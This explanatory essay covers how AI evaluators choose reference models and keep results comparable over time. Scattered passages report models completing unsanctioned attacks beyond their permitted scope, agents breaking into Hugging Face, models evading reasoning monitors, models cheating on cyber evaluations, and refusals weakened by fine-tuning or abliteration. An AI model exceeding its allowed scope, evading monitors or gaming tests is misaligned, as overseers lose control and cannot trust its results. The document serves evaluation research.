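Kaplan gave 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench to Qwen3.5-9B, twice each, with reasoning on. The unmodified model refused 87.1% of the time. A copy retrained on correct medical advice refused 78.6% of the time, and a copy retrained on harmful medical advice refused 62.3%.

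The harmfully trained copy is 24.8 points below the original model and 16.3 points below the other copy. The remaining 8.5 points separate the other copy from the original:

24.8 = 8.5 + 16.3

A clinic considering replacing the original model with the harmfully trained copy needs the 24.8-point difference, because its staff would face the whole change. The 16.3-point difference between the two retrained copies is the right one for a researcher studying the effect of the harmful answers, since the copies differ only in whether the answers were harmful. The remaining 8.5 points estimate the effect of retraining on harmless data. Kaplan cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

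He gives no intervals for these gaps, but they can be estimated roughly from a similar comparison. On the same 35 requests, the minimum detectable difference between the copy trained on 75% harmful answers and the copy trained on correct ones was 14.7 points. Dividing by 2.8 gives a standard error of about 5.3 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 10 points either way.

| Comparison | Fall in refusals | Rough 95% interval |
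|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice against the unmodified model | 24.8 | 15 to 35 |
| Harmful advice against correct advice | 16.3 | 6 to 27 |
| Correct advice against the unmodified model | 8.5 | −2 to 19 |

The first two intervals are probably too narrow, because a refusal rate near 62% varies more from sample to sample than one near 80% or 90%. With a standard error of 8 points, which is typical of Kaplan's refusal tests with reasoning off, the interval around the 16.3-point fall would only just exclude zero. His classifier detected the fall, but a second judge, which graded the replies from 1 to 7, showed a fall of only 0.18, indistinguishable from noise.

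Kaplan treats the 8.5-point fall as within the noise. His data therefore show that the harmfully trained copy refuses less than the original, but not how much of that loss retraining of any kind would have caused. It could be none, or more than half. By the square-root rule, reliably detecting a true fall of 8.5 points would take about 35 × (14.7/8.5)² ≈ 105 requests. Even that many would not account for random variation between training runs, which training a second copy with a new random seed would help to measure.

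In other settings, retraining on correct advice had larger effects. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained on correct advice had a refusal rate 31 points lower than the original's, and the Llama copy's was 19 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. If they hold up, an evaluator who used only the unmodified model as a reference would attribute the drop in refusals to the harmful answers, even though retraining on correct answers also lowers refusals.

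Using the unmodified model can also make an effect look too small. On self-interest with reasoning off, the original gave acceptable answers 82.8% of the time, the copy trained on correct advice 87.8%, and the copy trained on harmful advice 44.8%. The fall is 38 points from the original and 43 from the retrained copy. (The 5-point gain from correct advice is itself doubtful. It was no longer detectable once Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.)

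Retraining also has side effects unrelated to safety, and the retrained reference shares some of them. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before it answered. The copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the copy trained on harmful advice on 40%. Kaplan discarded those replies and asked again, so both copies' scores leave out some of their longest deliberations, while the original's score leaves out almost none.

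A retrained reference is only as good as the match between the two data sets. For medical advice, Kaplan had correct and harmful answers to the same questions, all from one published collection. For financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so he had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Part of the difference between the two copies trained on financial advice may therefore come from the style of the model that wrote the prudent answers.

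Kaplan advises organisations to retrain the model twice, once with the questionable part of their data and once without it, and to test both copies and the unmodified model on the same server. They can then report the difference between each pair.

### A new model and its predecessor

Developers usually compare a new model with the one it replaces. The two may differ in size, training data and training methods, so the comparison can show that behaviour changed but rarely why it changed.

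The newer model may also have had training that resembles the test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. It also clarified how one test, a honeypot that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, related to the training and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If developers train a new model on situations like those in a test, it may improve more on the test than elsewhere, and the older model won't have had the same preparation. Tests built after training reduce this problem, although they may still resemble the training material.

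The new model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to do so. If a monitor misses more of the new model's violations, it will flag the new model less often even if the model behaves no better. Evaluators could check this by giving the monitor known violations by each model and comparing how many it catches.

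Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can make it look like a large advance even when a competitor's model is already about as capable. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's results on expert-level security tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, 19 points more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already passed 68.6%. The tasks are part of a suite of 95, so the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview could easily be noise.

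### Is the older model safer or less able?

In AISI's September 2026 propensity test, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its permitted limits in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator might conclude that the older model is more obedient. But to complete an attack a model must both attempt it and succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

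Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, Astra would complete attacks in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show that two equally disobedient models could produce the gap AISI found.

The two models differ greatly in skill. In AISI's Zero Energy simulation, where attacking was the assigned task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. That task was different and probably harder, so the result can't show how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts failed in the propensity test. The 6.3% also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could sometimes carry out the forbidden attack. Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various unsanctioned activities more often than the older models. This is some evidence that the models differ in willingness,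 though many of those activities also take skill.

Evaluators could tell the two explanations apart by running the same job with the attack permitted. If GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded in nearly every run, its 6.3% would mostly reflect restraint. If it succeeded in only a fifth of runs, lack of skill could explain most of the gap. Counting failed attempts would also help, although a model that expects to fail may not try.

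Someone deciding whether to deploy GPT-6 Astra may not need to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol completes fewer attacks because it is more obedient or because it is less skilled, since a completed attack does the same damage either way. The reason matters more to a company that keeps using GPT-5.6 Sol because it seems more obedient. If the model is merely less skilled, better tools could raise its rate of completed attacks.

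AISI did test one other explanation, that GPT-6 Astra had misunderstood its limits. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack outside that scope. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. This could also affect the gap if one model notices signs of a simulation more often than the other.

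AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the two rates describe the models alone. Customers who use the models with the classifiers on should see fewer completed attacks.

### Removing the refusals

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it refuses the tasks. To check for this, developers can test a version that never had refusal training. People who have a model's weights can instead remove its refusals with abliteration, which finds a pattern of activations linked to refusing and suppresses it. If the altered model scores 60% and the ordinary one 20%, refusals probably account for much of the gap. If both score 20%, the model may lack the skill, or the alteration may have damaged the model.

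In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compares a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with American models available only through their developers' services. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model itself, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. It left model-level safeguards, the refusals trained into the weights, in place in every model. The scores could therefore still understate the ability of any model that declined some of the tasks.

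CAISI used a different configuration to evaluate the safeguards. It tested the American models as the public receives them and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone who downloaded it would run it. On ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI treats its misuse results for open-weight models as a lower bound because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

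Neither configuration fully shows which model would help an attacker more. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its system-level safeguards off, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. An ordinary attacker would have to use GPT-5.5 with its filters on, but could use GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. CAISI's capability scores include neither version.

### Competitors as references

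CAISI regularly compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

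In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, and an overall rating based on all the benchmarks.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
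| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

A 400-point lead in the overall rating means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, and Opus 4.6's 199-point lead means about three times. GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a gap that uncertainty in the two ratings could explain. The choice of reference matters much less in science and mathematics, because all four models score near the top.

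CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for cost because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI calculated these costs only from tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheap because it solved only easy tasks, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Because CAISI had already excluded more expensive models, the comparison doesn't show how DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs compare with those of American models in general.

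CAISI also expresses the gap in time. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two with non-public questions, which a developer is less likely to have trained on.

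The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions another CAISI finding, that the gap between the two countries' models is widening. The gap has stayed roughly constant on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The article also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Committing to benchmarks in advance guards against picking them for their results, but a different set could still show a different trend.

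The choice of reference model also depends on which skills are tested. AISI tested only cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found that it matched a four-month-old American model in cyber skills and a six-month-old one overall.

Adding a second reference model makes a result easier to interpret. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for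 GLM-5.2. Readers who saw only the American scores might dismiss Kimi K3 as far behind and would miss that it had overtaken GLM-5.2, another leading open-weight model.

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

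In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. Whether Claude or OpenAI's models did better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. OpenAI cautioned that it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, partly because each company knew its own models better.

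### The same harness or the best harness?

Evaluators comparing two models can run both in the same harness or run each in the harness that suits it best, and the two methods can give very different results. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing context (the material available to a model as it works).

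The 37.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the harness, since the model was the same. A competitor that scored 80% in the standard harness would be 17.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra's standard score and 19.9 points behind its score in the other harness. The foundation treats the standard score as the like-for-like figure, so the competitor would be ahead on that measure. But the competitor might also do better with features designed for it, and nobody would know by how much until somebody built them.

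A shared harness does not guarantee equal elicitation, because it may suit one model better than another. Giving each model its best harness avoids that problem, but evaluators then have to put comparable effort into each. If a developer spends months tuning tools for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the comparison will probably favor its own model.

CAISI combines the two. It ran the models on most agent tasks with the same basic software and token limits, but used the settings GLM-5.2's developer recommended for that model. As a positive control, it also reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check for errors in how it ran the model.

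A short instruction can change a model's score by more than the gap between models. For its three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. On each benchmark, GLM-5.2 and the four models CAISI compared it with scored within 4 points of one another, so using the prompt for only some of the models could have changed the ranking.

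Copying a reference score from another evaluator is risky for the same reason. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. If someone compared CAISI's score for one model with a developer's own score for another, these differences could account for part of the gap.

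Time limits can favour one model too. Help Net Security reports that in Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs and fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Both models had perfect success rates, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked more capable under that limit. AISI also noted that better agent software or a bigger budget could improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore show what it couldn't do with the resources it had, and more resources might narrow the gap.

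Models can also gain points by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one model cheats more often than the other and the evaluators don't notice, the difference in scores will overstate the difference in skill.

### Panels and fixed models

A single competitor may be unusual, so some evaluators use a panel of models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 13 Chinese and American models for tests of risks such as cyberattacks and deception. They wanted the models to vary in size, whether their weights were public, and whether they reasoned before answering. They also wanted to compare versions within a model family.

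A panel can show whether a result is typical, but comparing groups within it can mislead. Liu and colleagues label only one of their seven open models as a reasoning model, compared with four of their six proprietary ones. If the open models did worse on a safety test, the cause might be their openness or the fact that most of them don't reason, and reasoning made a large difference in Kaplan's experiments. Comparing the panel's two Qwen models, one open and one proprietary, avoids this problem because both reason. But the open one has 235 billion parameters and the proprietary one has over a trillion, so size could also explain a difference between their results.

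A panel's average also changes when its members do. If evaluators replace two old models with stronger ones, a new model can fall from above average to below average even though its own score hasn't changed.

A fixed open-weight model avoids this problem because evaluators can keep a copy of its weights and run it again later. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers for its 2026 assessment, and warned that evaluators who used an online service might get different results. A downloaded model's results can also vary with how evaluators run it. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 with less precise weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.

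As other models improve, a fixed model becomes less informative about how a new release compares with the alternatives, but evaluators can still use it to check whether the test's results are consistent over time. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of 8 July 2026 and 24.4% in the joint assessment published on 23 July. CAISI gave the first score an uncertainty of ±0.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If both assessments used the same weights, the evaluators probably ran or scored the test differently the second time. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 was 7.8 points in the joint assessment, but it would have been 10.8 if the evaluators had reused the older score.

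## How can results stay comparable when models, judges and tasks change?

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose 3 points between two assessments in July 2026. This was probably baseline drift, a change in the baseline that alters a comparison even though the model being compared with it has not changed.

Baseline drift can make last year's score a poor baseline for this year's model. It happens when developers update models without renaming them, the same model runs on different servers, evaluators replace their judge models or correct their tasks, or companies withdraw old models.

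### Updates under an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Most of GPT-4's drop seems to come from a change in how it followed the instruction to reason step by step, rather than from a loss of mathematical skill. The June version stopped working through the problem in writing, although the prompt asked it to, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on such a set whatever the model's skill. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for step-by-step reasoning, the two versions' scores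 were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%.

The update also made GPT-4 more cautious. It directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. Another model that directly answered 10 of the 100 would have looked safer than GPT-4 in March and less safe in June, even if it hadn't changed.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same between versions of a model while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers would change even if the same version answered the same questions twice, so Chen and colleagues measured this on an opinion survey. When they repeated the survey with the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did. Between the two versions, 27% changed. Comparing each version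 with itself is a null test, and it shows that randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a sharper reversal under a single model name. They used conversations from SpiralBench, in which one model plays a trusting user open to delusions and another is the chatbot under test. A judge model marks negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They accessed the chatbot through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. In August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the model under that name showed much more positive behaviour than negative.

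A second model name in the study, chatgpt-4o-latest, is a useful control because its results were about the same in both months. If the simulated user or the judge had changed, its results would probably have changed too. Still, the comparison uses only 14 conversations per model in each month, and the August results come from the benchmark's original run. The size of the October gap also depends on who graded the conversations. Kirgis and colleagues say it is of the same order of magnitude as the August gap, but their human graders found only about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative.

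Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that work on safety benchmarks is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under one name. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so an evaluator who chooses it is using a reference model that can change. That is useful for studying what ChatGPT's users receive today, but a comparison across months needs a fixed version.

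### Servers, judges, tasks and missing models

A model's results can change even when its weights don't. Results for Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. In his main series with reasoning on, the harmfully trained copies ran on different instances from the copy they were compared with, so a fall of 1 or 2 points there could come from the server, even if the statistical interval is narrow. The server effect is itself uncertain, because the intervals for the differences between instances included zero once Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.

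A single judge can be very consistent. When Kaplan's classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Replacing the judge is riskier, since the two judges in his earlier study differed by 0.36 points. Human graders also aren't interchangeable. In the SpiralBench study, the correlation between two people's marks for the same turns was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each person's marks correlated somewhat more closely with the GPT-5 judge's, at about 0.5.

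Evaluators also revise their own tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. In March, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and made a correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

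If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would now be 256 minutes. A new model with a corrected horizon of 300 minutes would be 44 minutes ahead of it. Someone who used the January figure would put the new model 20 minutes behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest level, Tier 4, now has 43 problems, down from 50. A model that solved the same 20 problems in both versions would score 40% on the original Tier 4 and 47% on the corrected one.

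However, correcting the problems can't explain most of the rise in Tier 4 scores. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a best score of about 5% at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were flawed and no model could get credit for them, the launch score would correspond to about 9% (5/0.58) on the sound problems. The correction matters much more when comparing two models whose scores are a few points apart.

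Sometimes a reference model becomes unavailable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained. An evaluator who had used GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a reference depended on that decision to keep using it. Once a company permanently withdraws a closed model, outsiders have only its old scores and any answers they saved.

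### Is it still the same model?

If a hosted model's score changes, evaluators need to know whether they are still testing the same model. With ordinary software, they could check by computing a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. They can't do this with a hosted model because they see only its name.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose that evaluators verify a model's identity by testing it instead of relying on its name. They point to an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model's name never changed. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

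In their terms, a model's name resolves to a configuration, which includes the weights, the developer's standing instructions, the safety filters, the software and the hardware. A name is stable over some context, such as a month or a country, if it always resolves to the same configuration throughout that context. A claim like "this model refuses 95% of harmful requests" is bound if the name is stable in every context where people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration that evaluators tested, but later users can't tell whether they have the same one.

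Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's labels meet this standard. OpenAI attached a "system fingerprint" to each response, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to fixed versions. A name that always referred to one configuration should have returned only one code.

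Every model name returned multiple codes. The most stable, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37, and the undated gpt-4.1 returned 223. The most common code for each name accounted for only 7 to 19% of its responses.

These counts show that the codes can't serve as identifiers, but not that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, and many of the changes could be as harmless as a move to a different machine. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint, and its newer interface doesn't provide it.

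Ristea and Mavroudis describe two better ways to verify a model's identity. One is cryptographic attestation, in which the developer runs the model inside secure hardware that signs each response together with a record of the weights and settings. Changing the weights or settings changes the record, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the weights. This would detect even a change the developer tried to hide, provided the developer set up the hardware honestly. But it needs the developer's cooperation and costly infrastructure that mostly doesn't exist yet.

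In behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider stores a model's answers to a set of questions and asks the questions again later to check whether the model has changed. Suppose, using figures from Chen and colleagues, that a model normally disagrees with its own earlier answers on 7% of questions, and an update raises this to 27%. With 100 questions, an unchanged model would rarely produce more than about 12 disagreements, and the updated one would nearly always exceed that. If the update raised disagreement only to 9%, detecting the change 80% of the time would take about 1,400 questions.

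A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model can answer these questions in about the same way even if its behaviour has changed elsewhere. A developer who knows the questions could also tune a new version to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing those regularly. If answers to the secret questions change while answers to the public ones don't, the developer may have tuned the model to pass.

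Neither method would be enough for a model that keeps learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that such a model would soon differ from the one that evaluators tested, without ever clearly becoming a new version. The post's suggestions include logs of what the model has learned and a limit on how far it may drift before evaluators must test it again. If evaluators repeat their tests, though, the model might learn to pass them. Frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, according to the post.

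### Keeping old results usable

The most reliable way to deal with baseline drift is to retest the reference model alongside each new model. Drift that affects both models then cancels out, as it does when toxicologists use concurrent controls. Evaluators therefore need a reference model they can still run in a year.

An open model with archived weights is the best choice of reference model, provided that evaluators also keep the software that runs it and a record of the settings. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on dated versions. These are better than names that the developer points to newer versions over time, since they at least distinguish one announced update from another. But the developer can withdraw a dated version, and outsiders can't confirm that everything behind the name has stayed the same.

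Evaluators should also store every answer so they can rescore it later. Kaplan, for example, applied a second kind of judge to replies he had already collected. Evaluators who switch to a new judge or correct the answer key can rescore the answers of all earlier models, including models that no longer exist. Rescoring doesn't work when the wording of a task or the tools have changed, because the old models might have answered differently. For agents, the final answer is often not enough to rescore, so evaluators need the full record of what the agent did and the state in which it left the system.

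Evaluators can detect drift with a control chart, a method that factories have used since the 1920s and medical laboratories use daily. They run the same reference model in every session and plot its score. The centre line is the model's average score over past sessions, and the control limits are usually three standard deviations above and below it.

Suppose a reference model has averaged 60 over 20 sessions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between sessions. The limits are

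60 ± 3 × 1.5 = 55.5 and 64.5

If nothing has changed and the scores follow a bell curve, a reading falls outside these limits only about once in 370 sessions. A reading of 66 is therefore a strong sign that something has changed, and the evaluators should find out what before they interpret any new model's score from that session.

A small, lasting shift may never push a reading past the limits. If the average moved from 60 to 62, most readings would still look normal. Evaluators therefore also look for runs, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. If the process is stable, any given eight readings in a row have less than a 1% chance of all falling on one side.

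The chart shows that something changed without showing what. Stored answers and archived weights help to find the cause.

| Check | If the result differs from before, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Score the reference's stored answers with today's judge | The judge |
| Run the archived weights again, with the old judge and harness | The server or its software |
| Run the archived weights on the old and new tasks | The tasks |
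| Repeat old questions to a hosted model while the archived one stays steady | The hosted model |

In the example, suppose the reference's stored answers scored 60 in an earlier session and today's judge gives the same answers 64. The change in judge then accounts for about 4 of the 6 extra points, and the remaining 2 are within the usual variation between sessions.

The archived model's score has to respond to the drift being tracked. If a model scores close to 0 or 100, its score will stay flat even if the harness has become much harder or easier for other models. Evaluators can avoid this by charting one weak model and one strong one.

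### Overlap runs

When evaluators deliberately change the test, they can run the reference model on both the old and new versions while both still work, which is called an overlap run.

Suppose the reference scores 40 in the old harness and 46 in the new one. A new model then scores 55 in the new harness. Compared with the reference's old score, it seems to have gained 15 points. But the new harness raised the reference's own score by 6 points, so the gain is

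(55 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 55 − 46 = 9

The old score of 40 cancels out of this calculation, so evaluators who only want to compare the new model with the reference don't need the old harness. The old harness is useful for comparing the new model with models that evaluators can no longer run. Suppose a retired model scored 30 in the old harness. On the old scale, the new model's score is about 55 − 6 = 49, which puts it about 19 points ahead of the retired model.

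This indirect comparison is less precise. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the 9-point gain has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The 19-point lead depends on four scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²) = 4. Each further change of harness adds two scores to the chain. After three changes, the standard error would be about 5.7 points, and by the 2.8-standard-error rule, evaluators could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Evaluators can reduce this error by running the reference more times at each changeover or by changing the harness less often.

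An overlap run requires a working old version, so evaluators have to do it before they switch off the old harness or lose access to the old judge.

### When one model's offset doesn't fit another

Subtracting 6 points from the new model's score assumes that the new harness raises every model's score by 6 points. The reference therefore has to be commutable, meaning that it responds to a change of harness as other models do. The term comes from laboratory testing, where a commutable standard responds to each test as ordinary samples do.

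Suppose a hospital buys a new cholesterol analyser and runs a control serum on the old machine and the new one. The new machine reads the serum 6% higher, but only because it reacts to a preservative in the serum. Patients' blood reads the same on both machines, so if the staff lower patients' results by 6%, they make every result wrong. To prevent this, laboratories measure a range of patient samples on both machines and check that the control serum shifts by about as much as the patient samples do.

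AI models can fail this requirement by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent the answers to an automatic checker. They asked for code only, and any extra text, such as the marks that format code for display, could make the answer fail. They then removed the extra text and checked the same answers again. The table shows the percentage that passed each check.

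| Model version | Answers as given | Extra text removed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10 | 70 | +60 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 22 | 46 | +24 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2 | 48 | +46 |

If evaluators had moved from the first scoring method to the second and used GPT-4's March version for the overlap run, they would have found an offset of zero and treated old and new scores as interchangeable. GPT-4's June version would then have seemed to improve from 10% to 70%, though only the scoring had changed.

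The scoring method also determines whether GPT-4 appears better or worse after the June update. Its score fell 42 points when the answers were scored as given, but rose 18 points when the extra text was removed. That gain amounts to 9 problems out of 50, and some of it may be luck. A company whose software runs the model's output directly needs the first result, because the extra text would have broken its software. The second result better measures whether GPT-4 could solve the problems.

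Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in the chat interface that ordinary users see. Human graders scored the strength of negative behaviour in each turn. Scores differed between the API and the chat interface, and the size of the gap varied. OpenAI describes both as using the same models, although filters, instructions and other settings may differ.

| Model | API | Chat interface | Offset |
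|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | −5.30 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | +0.31 |

If evaluators applied GPT-4o's offset to GPT-5, they would predict a score of −3.35 in the chat interface, on a scale that can't go below zero. A proportional correction predicts 1.14, which is possible but only about half the score the graders found. With 14 conversations in each condition, chance could explain much of that gap, but it could not easily explain why GPT-4o improved so much in the chat interface and GPT-5 did not.

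This also weakens the control in their comparison of August and October. GPT-4o's steady results make a general change in the test unlikely, but can't rule out a change that affected only GPT-5.

Evaluators can check for this problem by including several models in an overlap run. If three reference models gain 5, 6 and 7 points in a new harness, an offset of 6 is probably safe for similar models. If a fourth, which reasons before it answers, gains 20, evaluators shouldn't apply the offset of 6 to other reasoning models. The safest option is to run the new model in both harnesses too and measure its offset directly.

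### A scale with two fixed points

Evaluators eventually have to replace a benchmark altogether, because models reach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to keep one scale going as benchmarks come and go. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. They gave each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicted scores from the difference:

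score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The slope, α, measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score σ(3 × (1.77 − 2.0)), or 33%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.0)), or 88%.

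Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with both, so the fit works like a large network of overlap runs. But many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so a harness that raises one model's scores can also raise that model's estimated capability.

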